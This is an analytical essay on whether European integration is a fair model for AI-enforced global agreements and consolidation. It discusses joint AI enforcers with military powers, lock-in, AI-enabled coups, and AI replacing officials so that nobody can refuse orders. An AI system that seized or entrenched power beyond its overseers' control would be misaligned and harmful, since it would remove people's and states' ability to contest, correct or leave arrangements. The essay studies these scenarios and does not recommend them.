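# Where European integration fails as an analogy for AI-enforced global consolidation

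## What is being compared: the European Union and AI-enforced agreements

The European Union is an organisation of twenty-seven European states that make some of their laws together. It began in 1957, when six states signed a treaty in Rome founding the European Economic Community, and it grew through further treaties. The 1992 Maastricht Treaty gave the Union its name and included the aim of an "ever closer union among the peoples of Europe". Members share a single market, most share a currency, and their ministers pass laws that bind them all.

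Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in this history because they expect states to hand power to global institutions in a similar way, with AI systems enforcing the agreements. *Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative post on the internet forum LessWrong, cites the European Union as a precedent for states that create an enforcer over themselves, because its members "gave up slices of sovereignty in exchange for enforced cooperation". The post makes this comparison in only half a sentence. How far it holds depends on what the Union is and what the AI arrangement would be.

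### How the Union works

Two treaties of equal legal rank serve as the Union's de facto constitution. Under the Treaty on European Union (European Union, 2020), the Union may act only within the powers that its members have conferred on it. Every other power stays with them, and national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". To change the treaties, the governments must normally agree on the new text unanimously, and then every member state must ratify it under its own constitution, so a single national parliament can stop a reform that all the other members want.

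Four bodies do most of the work of making and applying law. The Commission, an executive whose members may not take instructions from any government, proposes nearly all legislation and oversees its application. The Council consists of one minister from each state. It passes laws jointly with the European Parliament, whose members voters elect directly every five years. The Court of Justice, with one judge from each state, interprets the law, hears cases that states, institutions and individuals bring, and answers questions that national courts send to it. (The European Council, despite its name, is a different body from the Council: there the heads of state or government set the Union's general direction, without legislating.)

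The Council decides most matters by qualified majority, which requires at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the Union's population. With twenty-seven members, that means at least fifteen states. A government can therefore vote against a law and still have to obey it. Institutions with this power over their members are supranational, and few international organisations have much of it.

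The Union's laws come in two main kinds. A regulation applies directly, word for word, in every member state (Article 288 of the second treaty; European Union, 2012). One example is the ban on extra charges for using a mobile phone while travelling in the Union, which the Parliament and the Council renewed with a new regulation when the old one expired in 2022 (European Union, *Types of legislation*). A directive binds each state only to a result, and each state must pass its own law to give effect to it, a step known as transposition. If a directive required every state to recycle a certain share of its glass by a certain year, one state might comply by putting a deposit on bottles and another by taxing landfill. EUR-Lex's *EU legal instruments* calls this freedom "margin for manoeuvre". Regulations don't need transposition, but they still need national inspectors, ministries and judges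 to take effect in practice. Union law also prevails over national law (the doctrine of primacy), and people can rely on it in national courts (the doctrine of direct effect).

Five features of this design matter for the comparison with AI. The Union works through its member states, whose governments sit in the Council, appoint the judges and answer for compliance. Any member may withdraw under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, as the United Kingdom did. The budget is small, at €192.77 billion for 2026, or 1.00 per cent of the members' gross national income (Council of the EU, *2026 EU budget*). The Union has virtually no force of its own. Even Europol, its police agency, may operate only in agreement with the state concerned, and Article 88 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union reserves coercive measures to national authorities (European Union, 2020). Finally,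 the Union relies on national implementation, because Article 291 of the same treaty leaves it to the member states to adopt the national measures its binding acts require.

An agreement can work through states without relying on them to implement its rules. Governments might still vote on every rule and answer for every breach while machines took over the work their officials now do, such as customs checks. Such an arrangement would closely resemble the European Union in how governments make rules, but not at all in how those rules are applied.

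### What an AI-enforced agreement would be

An AI-enforced agreement is an agreement between states that relies mainly on AI systems, rather than governments, to detect, prevent or punish breaches. It need not be about AI and could cover missiles, fishing or tariffs.

Its advocates want to solve what scholars of war call the commitment problem, the inability of parties to make believable promises about their own future conduct. Two rival states might both gain by cutting their armies and spending the money elsewhere. But once one has disarmed, nothing forces the other to do the same. Each can see this in advance, so neither disarms. Citizens can rely on a court to enforce their contracts, but states have no court above them that they would trust with weapons. *Freeing Thucydides* takes its title from a version of this problem, the danger that a declining power will fight a rising one while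 it still can. It proposes an AI that detects and punishes cheating. The AI would also need to receive each side's secrets without leaking them to the other.

No AI-enforced agreement exists. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) describes most current efforts to govern AI as limited to transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint. The comparison is therefore between an institution with a long record and a group of proposals, which vary widely in how much the AI could do without a further decision by a government. Suppose, for example, that two rival states have agreed not to attack each other's electricity grids.

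In the lightest form of agreement, the AI only monitors. It watches networks for signs of an attack, identifies the attacker and reports to both governments. They still decide how to respond, but with better evidence.

Further along, the AI refuses orders that would breach the agreement. This idea grew out of work on law-following AI, which Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes as AI agents that refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means. An agent is an AI system that takes an instruction in ordinary language and carries out the task over many steps on its own. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article by legal scholars, extends the idea to states. A treaty-following agent carries out its government's instructions loyally, except where they would breach a named treaty. If an intelligence service ordered such an agent to break into the rival's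 grid, the agent would refuse that order and continue with the rest of its work. Such agents are attractive partly because they reduce the need for monitoring, which can expose things that a state has good reason to hide. The agents still belong to the state that deploys them, and the article favours a legal rule that would hold the state responsible for what they do.

The strongest form of AI-enforced agreement uses a joint enforcer, an AI system that the parties build together and give the power to hold them to their agreement. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of how durable institutions could become once AI matches human abilities, sketches how this could work. Parties who disagree about values but can settle on a compromise would design AI systems that embody it and equip them to enforce it, with military capabilities if necessary. In the example, the enforcer might respond by disabling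 the attacker's own networks. Every party would have agreed to the enforcer beforehand, even though no government would have chosen that response at the time.

The term "AI-enforced" can describe a system that detects and reports violations, one that refuses to help commit them, or one with something close to a sovereign's power to compel compliance. A similarity between the European Union and one of these may not hold for the others.

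### Singleton, lock-in and contestability

Global consolidation is the gathering of decisive power over the world into one authority or one binding set of rules. Complete consolidation would produce a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This could be a world government, a victorious empire or a joint enforcer that nobody could overrule. *Freeing Thucydides* uses "singleton" slightly more narrowly, for whoever holds all the hard power (weapons and other means of compulsion), and allows that such a holder might leave culture and much else alone. The European Union is far from being a singleton in either sense, even within its own borders, where the armies belong to the member states.

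People worry about consolidation chiefly because it might be permanent, which is usually called lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours run their course. The paper rejects the definition in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), on which lock-in makes key features "almost impossible to change". Ord's definition requires a list of who could make the change and what options they have, which is hard to draw up when some of the actors are AI systems whose designers built them to disfavour the change. The paper acknowledges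 that its own definition does not distinguish a society that rashly fixed its values from one that thought for a long time and is simply unlikely to change its mind.

An authority is contestable if those it binds can resist, amend, reverse or leave it, and can bear the consequences of doing so. A state's right to leave exists only on paper if leaving would cut off electricity to its own cities.

Resisting means staying in without complying, or complying late or in part, as a government does when it misses the deadline for transposing a directive. Amending means changing the rules through the procedure they provide, which in the European Union is slow and requires unanimous agreement and ratification. Reversing means taking back a power already given. The Union's treaty amendment rules allow this, since proposals may reduce the Union's powers as well as increase them. There is also a more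 limited route in fields where the Union and the states share the power to legislate, because the states recover that power to the extent that the Union decides to stop using it. Leaving means ending the obligation altogether.

Any member state can resist or leave on its own, but amending and reversing require allies, and changing the treaties requires the agreement of every other member. A government without allies can therefore only resist or leave, and resisting is usually less damaging to it. This is why it matters so much whether an AI-enforced agreement would leave room for resistance.

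Lock-in concerns how likely an arrangement is to last, while contestability concerns whether its members are able to change it. A world whose people were content might be locked in even though they could change everything tomorrow. A badly designed enforcer might be impossible for any state to resist and still break down within ten years. An arrangement that is hard to contest therefore won't necessarily last. A joint enforcer need not be incontestable, either. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it could be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting. The builders of an enforcer could include an amendment procedure or an exit clause, if they could agree on one and if the machine followed it.

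### What the analogy is for, and when it fails

People who invoke the Union in this connection want it to do one of three jobs.

One use of the analogy is to predict drift, the growth of an authority by small steps that nobody voted on as a whole. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that early agreements between states will ratchet toward comprehensive ones, possibly very fast, because if a deal acceptable to everyone exists, everyone would rather take their hard power off the table for good. The post doesn't base this forecast on Europe, but European history is the obvious place to look for a ratchet, and the Union's treaty contains a small one. Under Article 48, the heads of government can unanimously move a policy field from unanimous to majority voting without a full treaty revision. Any national parliament can block the move within six months, and the procedure excludes decisions with military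 implications, which is where the post expects the AI ratchet to begin.

Others use the Union to judge whether a global authority would be legitimate. The Union's critics say it has a democratic deficit because decisions have moved to European bodies that voters cannot effectively control. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik (2002) replied in *In Defence of the ‘Democratic Deficit’* that the Union looks undemocratic only beside an ideal that no government meets, and that it compares well with existing democracies. If he is right, a global authority on the European pattern might be acceptable too. But part of his case is that the Union's powers are limited, since "at a first approximation" it "does not tax, spend, implement or coerce". That part applies to an AI enforcer only if the enforcer's powers are similarly limited.

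One argument is that states that join an AI-enforced agreement step by step could also withdraw from it, because a member can leave the European Union and the United Kingdom has done so. Whether such an agreement would be reversible remains to be judged.

For any of these purposes, the analogy fails if the conclusion about Europe depends on a feature of the Union that the AI arrangement lacks and has no substitute for. An AI enforcer would act much faster than the Commission, for instance, but that counts against the analogy only if slowness is part of what keeps European enforcement open to challenge, which needs an argument. The result also depends on the design of the agreement. On reversibility, the analogy may well hold if AI only monitors and governments decide every response, but it would fail for a joint enforcer with weapons. The analogy can also fail for one purpose and hold for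 another, since the Union might be a decent guide to how states gradually enter an agreement but a poor guide to how they would leave it.

Even where the analogy holds, it rests on a single case, which people chose because integration went further there than in other regions. Nobody can rerun European history without one of the five features to see which of them mattered. Four have been there from the start, and the explicit right to leave was added only in 2009, so there has never been a period in which the Union had an army and its members could still leave. The other precedent in *Freeing Thucydides*, the federation of the American states, makes it harder to generalise, because those states did hand control of hard power to the centre, and that is the feature that matters most for an AI enforcer.

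A single case can refute a claim that something always happens. Sixty-nine years after the Treaty of Rome, the members' armies are still national, which counts against any claim that integration, once begun, must end in pooled military force. But a single case cannot establish that something usually happens, and it is even weaker evidence about conditions it never included, such as an enforcer that does not need its members' officials.

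## The case that European integration is a fair model

European governments that had fought two world wars against each other gave up powers one at a time, each time for a practical reason. Forty years later they shared laws in fields that the first treaty did not cover, and officials and judges enforced those laws. If an AI could enforce agreements more reliably, governments might integrate in the same way and go further.

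### Monnet's method and Haas's theory of spillover

Jean Monnet, a French planning official, drafted the proposal that Robert Schuman, France's foreign minister, announced on 9 May 1950. Under the proposal, France and West Germany would put all their coal and steel production under a common High Authority, and other European countries could join. "Europe will not be made all at once, or according to a single plan", Schuman declared, as quoted on the European Union's page about the declaration. It would grow through concrete achievements that first created "a de facto solidarity". The Centre d'Information sur les Institutions Européennes, in *75 years of the Schuman Declaration* (2025), calls this the strategy of "small steps".

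Monnet had good reason to start with coal and steel, because armies needed both. A government that shared control of its steel mills would find it hard to rearm in secret, so France would not have to rely on Germany's promises. The Schuman Declaration promised to make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". European integration most closely resembles the AI proposals in this respect, since they also aim to give rivals a firmer guarantee than each other's promises.

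The American political scientist Ernst Haas studied the new coal and steel organisation in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) and used it to build a general theory called neofunctionalism. Its central idea is spillover, the claim that integration in one field creates pressure to integrate the next. As Niemann and Schmitter explain in *Neofunctionalism* (2009), scholars came to distinguish three sources of that pressure.

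Functional spillover happens because the parts of an economy depend on each other. A common market in coal achieves little if each government can still set railway charges that favour its own mines, so governments that want the coal market to work have a reason to agree on transport too. Political spillover happens when people redirect their efforts to the European level. Once a European body decides questions about steel, steel firms and trade unions lobby that body, and those who gain from it ask for more. Haas's colleague Leon Lindberg added that thousands of national civil servants met in European committees and got used to solving problems together. Cultivated spillover comes from the European institutions themselves. The Commission could put together packages in which each government conceded something in one field and gained in another, and its staff had an interest in a wider mandate.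 Haas expected governments to gradually lose control of the institutions they had created.

The theory doesn't require voters to want a united Europe. Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold thought a "permissive consensus" was enough, meaning a public that favoured integration, or was at least indifferent to it, and left the matter to its leaders.

### From coal and steel to the single market

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the coal and steel treaty in 1951. In 1957 they signed two more in Rome, one for atomic energy and one for the European Economic Community, and both took effect on 1 January 1958, according to the Council of the EU's *The Schuman Declaration*. The six abolished customs duties among themselves ahead of schedule and began running a common agricultural policy.

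The process then stalled in 1965, when President Charles de Gaulle withdrew French ministers from the Council because he objected to plans for financing the farm policy and to the coming move to majority voting. France returned about seven months later, after its partners accepted, in effect, that a government could hold up a decision affecting its very important interests. Integration stayed slow through the 1970s, when growth fell and unemployment rose. It revived in 1985 with a Commission programme to remove the remaining barriers to the movement of goods, services, people and capital. The Single European Act, which twelve states signed in 1986, allowed the Council to pass most of the necessary laws by qualified majority. The single market opened on 1 January 1993, almost forty-two years after the coal and steel treaty.

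Spillover continued with the free movement of persons, which Niemann and Schmitter give as a case of strong functional pressure. If France stops checking passports at its border with Germany, anyone who can enter Germany can enter France, so France gains an interest in how Germany guards its external borders and who gets a German visa. Asylum raised the same difficulty, because someone refused by one country could travel to another and apply again. Governments that had agreed to open a market ended up writing common rules on visas and refugees.

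Every member state had to ratify each treaty in this sequence, and Danish and Irish voters approved the Single European Act in referendums. But a French deputy who voted on the 1951 treaty was deciding about mines, mills and German power. Nobody at that time asked European voters whether they wanted to end up with common rules on visas. By the time some governments held referendums on the result, most of it already existed.

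An essay on E-International Relations, an academic website, describes the method as "integration by stealth". That is a little unfair to Schuman, who said publicly from the start that the coal and steel pool would be "a first step in the federation of Europe" (quoted by the Robert Schuman Foundation, 2011). But voters never had a say on the whole route, and Europe has not become a federation.

This last fact would have surprised Haas, who first thought spillover was more or less automatic and predicted a European political community before the end of the Rome treaty's twelve-year transitional period. After de Gaulle's boycott and the slow years that followed, he declared his theory obsolete in the mid-1970s. It was revived in the 1980s, with qualifications. Philippe Schmitter, Haas's former student, listed other ways governments can respond when integration in one field causes problems in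 another: set up a separate body that they control, give the existing institutions more authority over the same subjects, muddle through, or take powers back, which he called "spill-back". Arne Niemann stressed the forces that work against integration, such as attachment to national sovereignty and the domestic opponents whom a government has to placate. He also argued that functional pressure works only where decision-makers find it compelling.

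Anyone who wants Europe as a model should use this revised theory, in which a step in one field often makes the next step more attractive and governments often take it, sometimes after a long delay. The later neofunctionalists Niemann and Schmitter pointed out that neither de Gaulle nor Margaret Thatcher stopped the Community from gaining tasks and authority in the longer run. But they wrote before the United Kingdom left, which is the clearest case of spill-back so far.

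### The commitment problem and an AI enforcer

*Freeing Thucydides* starts instead with the causes of war. The post credits its main idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and takes its account of those causes from the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell. War destroys things, so there is almost always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting, even if one side is nearly certain to win. But states hide or exaggerate their strength, which makes the right settlement hard to find, and they face a commitment problem, meaning that neither side can trust the other to keep it.

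An invented example shows how the commitment problem can cause a war that neither side wants. Two countries, A and B, dispute a province that yields one billion euros a year, and both care about the next ten years. A war would cost each country one billion euros, and the winner would keep the province. If they fight today, A has a 70 per cent chance of winning. But B is growing fast, and in a year A's chance will be only 30 per cent.

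If they fight now, A can expect six billion, which is 70 per cent of the ten billion at stake less one billion for the cost of the war, and B can expect two billion. Both would do better under a deal that gave A seven billion over the ten years and B three. But after the first year nine billion would remain, and B could expect 5.3 billion from a war, which is 70 per cent of the nine less one billion. That is far more than the deal would leave it, so B would break the deal. The most B would then concede without a fight is 3.7 billion. Even if A took the whole of the first year's yield as well, it would end up with 4.7 billion, less than the six it can expect from attacking now. So A attacks, and the war wastes two billion, although both sides knew of a better outcome. B might sincerely intend to keep its promise, but A can't rely on that, because keeping it will be against B's interest after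 the first year.

An enforcer that could make B keep the deal would save both countries the war. The post cites the American and European unions as evidence that states can build an enforcer over themselves. It argues that AI could make a global one possible, because an AI could come with strong guarantees that it would follow a specific set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer.

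The post sets two conditions. The AI systems must be able to construct such a deal, and the humans must trust them.

The condition about constructing the deal could fail if states forbade their AI systems to bargain. According to the post, such a ban probably wouldn't last, since leaders could bargain directly or use other systems, unless a country had already used the same commitment technology to lock itself out of deals. The condition could also fail because the parties lack information. Inspecting an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, doesn't reveal how it will act. One side might sabotage a jointly trained system, and every method of checking needs checking itself. The reply is that the parties need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative, and that advanced AI systems could train a successor together or keep its weights in joint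 custody. The European comparison cannot settle whether any of this could work, because that is a technical question.

Conflicting goals are less of an obstacle than they seem. A state with a 70 per cent chance of winning everything in a war would do better with a lottery that gave it the same 70 per cent chance and destroyed nothing. Only parties that value each other's losses for their own sake would refuse, because they would count the destruction as a benefit. The post treats that case as contrived, but it may be less so, since some leaders in history have wanted their enemies to suffer.

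The argument about trust is that leaders will already depend on AI systems to run their armies and economies. The same systems would negotiate the deal, explain to the leader why it beats the alternative, and perhaps later enforce it. With that trust in place, small agreements could begin to ratchet up to comprehensive ones.

The post acknowledges two ways this could go badly. The deals might take so long to work out that one actor gains a decisive advantage first. A settlement would also serve whoever held power when the parties made it, so if the AI systems were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the great powers could permanently expropriate everyone else.

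Readers' comments were divided. One commenter thought something like this quite likely if several actors reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches human abilities across the board). They welcomed the prospect because binding deals would weaken competitive pressures that might otherwise erode what people value. Another complained that the post ignores an obvious alternative, in which rising stakes make the fear of losing intolerable and somebody attacks. This commenter wanted an argument that AI will improve coordination faster than it raises the danger of one side taking everything.

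The post only partly answers this serious objection. It accepts that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but relies on higher stakes to push the parties toward negotiation. In the example above, the fast shift in power that makes an enforcer so valuable also drives A to attack this year, so the enforcer has to be ready before A's opportunity closes.

### Raising stability by degrees

*AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason to think that an enforcer could do some good before states finish building it. The paper proposes a joint enforcer, though it labels that proposal speculative. It also suggests that an institution could start out only moderately stable and become more so over time. The builders might first aim for something that would survive a few decades, then use that time to extend its expected life to a few centuries, and so on.

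Starting small would make lock-in easier. The founders wouldn't have to fund permanence at the outset, and they wouldn't need the technology for it then either, since they could learn from running the early versions. They could also put off the hardest question, which is what exactly to make permanent. A group reluctant to fix its values could first make society stable in other respects and settle the values as it grew more confident. There might then be no identifiable moment of lock-in, although the outcome could be just as fixed.

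*AGI and Lock-in* also explains why the first step might be attractive. If AI speeds up technological and social change, people in power could face several generations' worth of upheaval within their own lifetimes and would want protection from it. That protection might require large fixed investments, such as central enforcement of international agreements. Once these were made, a little more investment could add a great deal more stability, though other costs might rise.

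This resembles European spillover in that a first step, taken for a limited and sensible reason, makes the next one easier, so nobody has to decide on the end state in advance. But in Europe, integration in one field often created a problem that only further integration could solve. Here, the first investment makes further investment cheap, so a government could stop at the first stage without anything breaking down. That was harder for European governments once they had opened their borders.

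### How much of the argument depends on Europe

The reasoning about the commitment problem doesn't depend on Europe. Neither does the claim that an AI could follow rules more faithfully than human officials do, and European history provides no evidence for or against that claim. *AGI and Lock-in* makes its argument without appealing to the Union.

The European Union shows that sovereign states can build an enforcer over themselves, and its founders had been at war six years earlier. It is much weaker evidence about today's rivals, because West Germany had no army in 1950 and American power protected both it and France. Neither was deciding whether to strike before the other grew too strong. The American states, when they formed their union, had recently fought a war on the same side. Niemann and Schmitter accept the criticism that neofunctionalism is not a general theory of integration, because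 it assumes democracies with developed and varied economies. The powers most likely to need an AI enforcer do not all fit that description.

Without the precedents, the post's argument could still hold, but it would lose its answer to that sceptic. It would rest on the prediction that leaders will sign any deal better than the alternative, with theory but no example to support it.

European integration is weaker evidence than it appears for the prediction that agreements will ratchet, which is where one would expect it to help most. In *Freeing Thucydides* the parties look ahead, see that an open contest would leave them worse off, and choose a permanent settlement. Haas, by contrast, described governments that stumbled from one decision to the next with little idea of the consequences. When European governments did think about permanence, they kept their armies and in 2009 gave themselves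 an explicit right to leave. A defender of the post can reply that nobody had offered them an enforcer worth trusting with more. That may be true, but then the European record doesn't show whether states would choose a final settlement if they could.

The comparison is stronger if its defenders rely on spillover rather than the far-sighted ratchet. Suppose two powers cap their long-range missiles and appoint an AI system to check the cap. A rocket that launches satellites can be modified to carry a warhead, so the system needs access to both space programmes. A secret factory could build uncounted missiles, so the system also needs access to the factories that make rocket engines, and then to their suppliers. At each stage both governments have a good reason to agree. After ten years the system monitors much of their heavy industry, which neither government would have accepted at the start.

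The other kinds of spillover have counterparts too. Companies that build the monitoring systems would lobby for more monitoring, as steel firms lobbied the High Authority. The AI systems that negotiated the deals could act as brokers, as the Commission did. They could have more influence than the Commission had, because European governments got their advice from their own officials, whereas in the post's scenario the same system might be the leader's adviser, the negotiator and the enforcer.

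This version does not require leaders to foresee where they are heading, and European history supports it. It also predicts less. Europe took four decades to go from coal and steel to the single market, with a boycott and a stagnant decade on the way, and military power stayed outside the process. A plan for a common European army failed in the French parliament in 1954, while the economic plans that followed succeeded. Given that record, one would expect AI-enforced agreements to widen in some fields and stall in others, with the slowest progress on weapons. The post instead predicts that agreements will begin with weapons and settle most things quickly and permanently.

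## The case that the model fails because the Union depends on its states

Spillover explains how the Union took on so many tasks, but Moravcsik emphasized how little it can do by itself. He complained that scholars pay disproportionate attention to the few fields where spillover has happened. In 2002, answering fears of a "superstate" in Brussels run by unelected officials, he argued that the Union could not become one because its members had kept almost everything a superstate would need.

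### Moravcsik's account of a limited Union

The Union's narrow mandate mostly covers cross-border economic activity, such as trade, farm products, competition and the currency, along with the environmental and consumer rules that trade makes necessary. The states have kept taxation, welfare, defence, policing, education and culture. Moravcsik listed the five subjects that mattered most to voters in most west European democracies (health care, education, law and order, pensions and social security, and taxation) and found that none was primarily the Union's responsibility.

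The Union also has little money. Moravcsik put its revenue ceiling at 1.3 per cent of the members' GDP, and the states had to renew the main spending programmes unanimously. A government that disliked the Union's priorities could often outspend it. France gained more than any other country from the common agricultural policy, yet two-thirds of French farm spending came from national sources, as Moravcsik noted in a shorter version of his argument in the magazine Prospect (2003).

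The Union employed fewer than 30,000 people, about one-fortieth of the US federal civilian workforce, so it relied on national parliaments and civil services to apply nearly all its laws. Moravcsik wrote in Prospect that governments find it hard to avoid complying forever, but they can bend a law to favour a domestic group and delay applying it for a long time. The Union had no army, police or significant capacity to investigate, and he saw no realistic prospect that it would get them.

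Procedure also limits the Union, because a law has to get past the Commission, the Council, the Parliament and, if challenged, the Court. When Moravcsik wrote, ministers needed about three-quarters of the weighted votes in the Council, but the present qualified majority is somewhat easier to reach. A government that dislikes the result can sometimes opt out, go ahead with a smaller group of members, or take the matter to another international organisation.

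The Union does run monetary policy, competition policy and the day-to-day conduct of trade negotiations largely by itself. Moravcsik defended this by pointing out that national democracies also shield central banks, courts and prosecutors from everyday politics. Most such bodies, he wrote, arise from "the logic of commitment", because people who have struck a bargain want someone impartial to carry it out. That describes a joint enforcer fairly well, and advocates of one could use the same defence. But his defence was that the Union delegates only what democracies already delegate, such as setting interest rates and deciding cases, and democracies keep their armies under elected governments.

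Moravcsik also thought legislators had less need to watch the Union closely because it lacked the money, staff and legal authority to do much in new fields.

### The argument from dependence

These articles are not about AI, but the facts in them supply most of an argument against using Europe as a guide to it. If the Union is safe because it can't act without its states, an authority that could act without them would need some other safeguard. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

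1. An authority that needs others to act must keep enough of their consent for them to go on acting.
2. The European Union needs its member states for nearly everything it does.
3. An AI-enforced agreement might not need the states it binds.
4. So the European record of reversibility, in which states have delayed decisions, refused them and once left altogether, does not carry over to an AI-enforced agreement.

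The consent in premise 1 can be grudging. Officials may go along out of habit, for the salary or from fear, but whoever frightens them must also be willing. *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, applies this to dictators, who rely on soldiers to use force, civil servants to govern and workers to keep the economy going. A Forethought researcher made the same point about Ghana in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, saying that the other parts of society had "to play ball" for the country to function well.

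The Union has often had to pay for consent. According to Moravcsik, Britain, Greece and Spain all joined on poor financial terms, and each then obstructed European legislation until it received money. He traces the Union's regional policy to Britain's 1975 referendum on whether to stay in. These governments were using their votes, and the parties to an AI-enforced agreement could give each other votes too. European states also have leverage because the Union needs their officials, and that would be harder to preserve. Once a machine can do the officials' work more cheaply, keeping them would mean deliberately paying for a slower and less reliable system.

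The exceptions to premise 2 allow a rough test. If the Union stays open to challenge because it depends on its states, its decisions should be hardest to contest in the fields where it acts by itself. Monetary policy fits this prediction. The European Central Bank can limit the emergency credit that a country's banks receive. In June 2015 it stopped raising the limit for Greek banks, and the Greek government had to close them. Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms in a referendum on 5 July, and about a week later their government accepted terms that were no milder. Moravcsik had already argued that the bank was more independent of political pressure than any national central bank, and that this was the Union's most important unjustified departure from national practice. The test is imperfect because the governments had deliberately insulated the bank by treaty, and because Greece owed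 the other members so much money that they could have pressed it hard in any case.

To illustrate premise 3, suppose that several countries agree to cap their cod catch. Under the European approach, each government's own inspectors check the boats. A minister who faces angry fishermen before an election can send out fewer inspectors. The catch rises, the other countries complain, and after some years they may all settle on a different cap. Now suppose that the countries have instead built an AI system that tracks every boat by satellite and suspends its landing permit as soon as it exceeds its share. The cap will hold even if the minister sends every inspector home. She can ask the other countries to amend the agreement, or she can order an attack on the system, but she can no longer quietly weaken enforcement.

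An AI-enforced agreement might still be reversible, but the case for that would have to rest on the agreement's design rather than on Europe's example. The argument assumes that the Union has stayed open to challenge mainly because it depends on its states. If the main reason is something else, which an AI-enforced agreement could also have, the European record might still apply.

### Why past regimes fell, and what automation would change

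*AGI and Lock-in* supports premise 3 by explaining why the governments of sovereign states have not lasted, and why the same causes might weaken once AI can do any task a person can.

Foreign powers can bring down a regime, as the Allies did Hitler's after twelve years. Outsiders can also weaken a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom the paper cites, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no outsiders, and neither would an agreement that included every state. The Union has always had prosperous neighbours that did not join, such as Norway and Switzerland, and its citizens can compare their lives with those of people there.

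Rulers also die, and their successors may want something else. Caplan considers this by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that death matters less, since it found that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. AI systems don't age, and their owners can keep copies of them in many places. Treaties already outlive the people who sign them, but new ministers and judges often read an old treaty differently. A system that kept applying the founders' reading would end such reinterpretation.

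New technology has changed what people value, as when printing helped spread Protestantism. *AGI and Lock-in* expects such changes to matter less if one coalition is so far ahead that no invention would let a rival overtake it.

The last cause, rebellion from within, bears most directly on the European comparison. Many regimes fell because people they relied on, such as soldiers or security forces, turned against them or stood aside while others did. If AI systems that reliably shared the regime's goals did these people's work, nobody would be in a position to stand aside. Rebels have sometimes won even when the regime's supporters fought them, but according to the paper this is implausible once the regime is far enough ahead of its population in power. Because such an institution would not need outsiders for anything essential, they could do it little harm without attacking it.

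European governments resist Union law mostly through inaction. A government that objects to a directive lets the deadline pass, drafts a weak law or hires too few inspectors, and this works because nobody else will do the job. AI could weaken this form of resistance inside each state. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces people in government, "nobody will be left to refuse or slow-roll" unlawful orders. If a country ran its customs service with AI agents that followed a treaty, its ministers would keep their legal powers over the service but could not delay or weaken its enforcement of the treaty unless they switched the agents off and hired people again.

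A regime that feared active harm could watch everyone. In 2022, according to *AGI and Lock-in*, it cost about ten dollars an hour to rent eight AI chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people round the clock would have cost about 700 trillion dollars a year, several times the output of the world economy. The paper relies on the price of computing continuing to fall, by a factor of between six and three hundred per decade. A three-hundredfold fall would cut the cost to about 2.3 trillion dollars a year. Enforcing a treaty would usually cost far less, because states have fewer ways to break a missile or fishing treaty than individuals have to plot a revolt.

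The account supports premise 3 only in part. It addresses whether such an institution would be feasible, not whether anyone is likely to build one. It assumes that builders can make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do. It also assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which the cod agreement would not have.

A more modest enforcer could still work without the states' officials, but it could not stop a state determined to destroy it, because states have armies. Automation would then remove the mild forms of resistance and leave the violent ones. Governments would probably challenge such an agreement less often than European governments challenge the Union, but their challenges would be more dangerous.

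### Limits on power and competition for power

In *Why There is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (2006), Follesdal and Hix accepted much of Moravcsik's description. They agreed that the need for large majorities pushes European policy towards the centre, and that the results may be close to what the average European voter wants. They denied that this was enough to make the Union democratic, because in a democracy people also compete for office and argue about the direction of policy. Without that, they thought, a system is at best "an enlightened form of benevolent authoritarianism".

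European voters could not choose between rival candidates to run the Union or between rival programmes for it. National elections were decided on national questions, and elections to the European Parliament mostly were too. This has changed a little, as European parties named candidates for Commission president before the elections of 2014, 2019 and 2024, but in 2019 the national governments chose someone who had not been a candidate.

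Follesdal and Hix gave several reasons why political competition matters even when policy is good. If nobody can remove a benevolent ruler, people have no assurance that he or his successor will govern well in future. People also work out what they want partly by listening to parties argue, so nobody can say what Europeans would choose until they have heard that argument. Moravcsik had attributed voters' low interest in European questions to the nature of the subjects, but Follesdal and Hix replied that voters take little interest in a subject when no party offers them a choice on it. Voters who dislike a European policy but have no opposition to support also find it hard to separate opposing the policy from opposing the Union.

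Checks on power can also protect bad laws. Follesdal and Hix cite the United States, where the gun lobby has repeatedly used the country's many veto points to block controls that most of the public supports.

Follesdal and Hix's argument doesn't refute the four steps, which concern whether states can resist, undo or leave an arrangement, whereas Follesdal and Hix ask whether voters can change who governs and what they do. But it does show that Europe sets a lower standard. Governments can challenge the Union, chiefly through obstruction and exit, but voters who want it to pursue a different policy have much less power to do so. An AI-enforced agreement as contestable as the Union could therefore still leave ordinary people with very little say.

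Even a narrow rule has winners and losers, so if Follesdal and Hix are right, the people living under a joint enforcer would need some way to propose a different rule and win support for it. This would be true even if the enforcer did only a few things, such as preventing attacks on electricity grids. Their reply therefore also weakens a defence that the enforcer's builders might draw from Moravcsik's argument, which is that an enforcer with so few tasks would need no politics.

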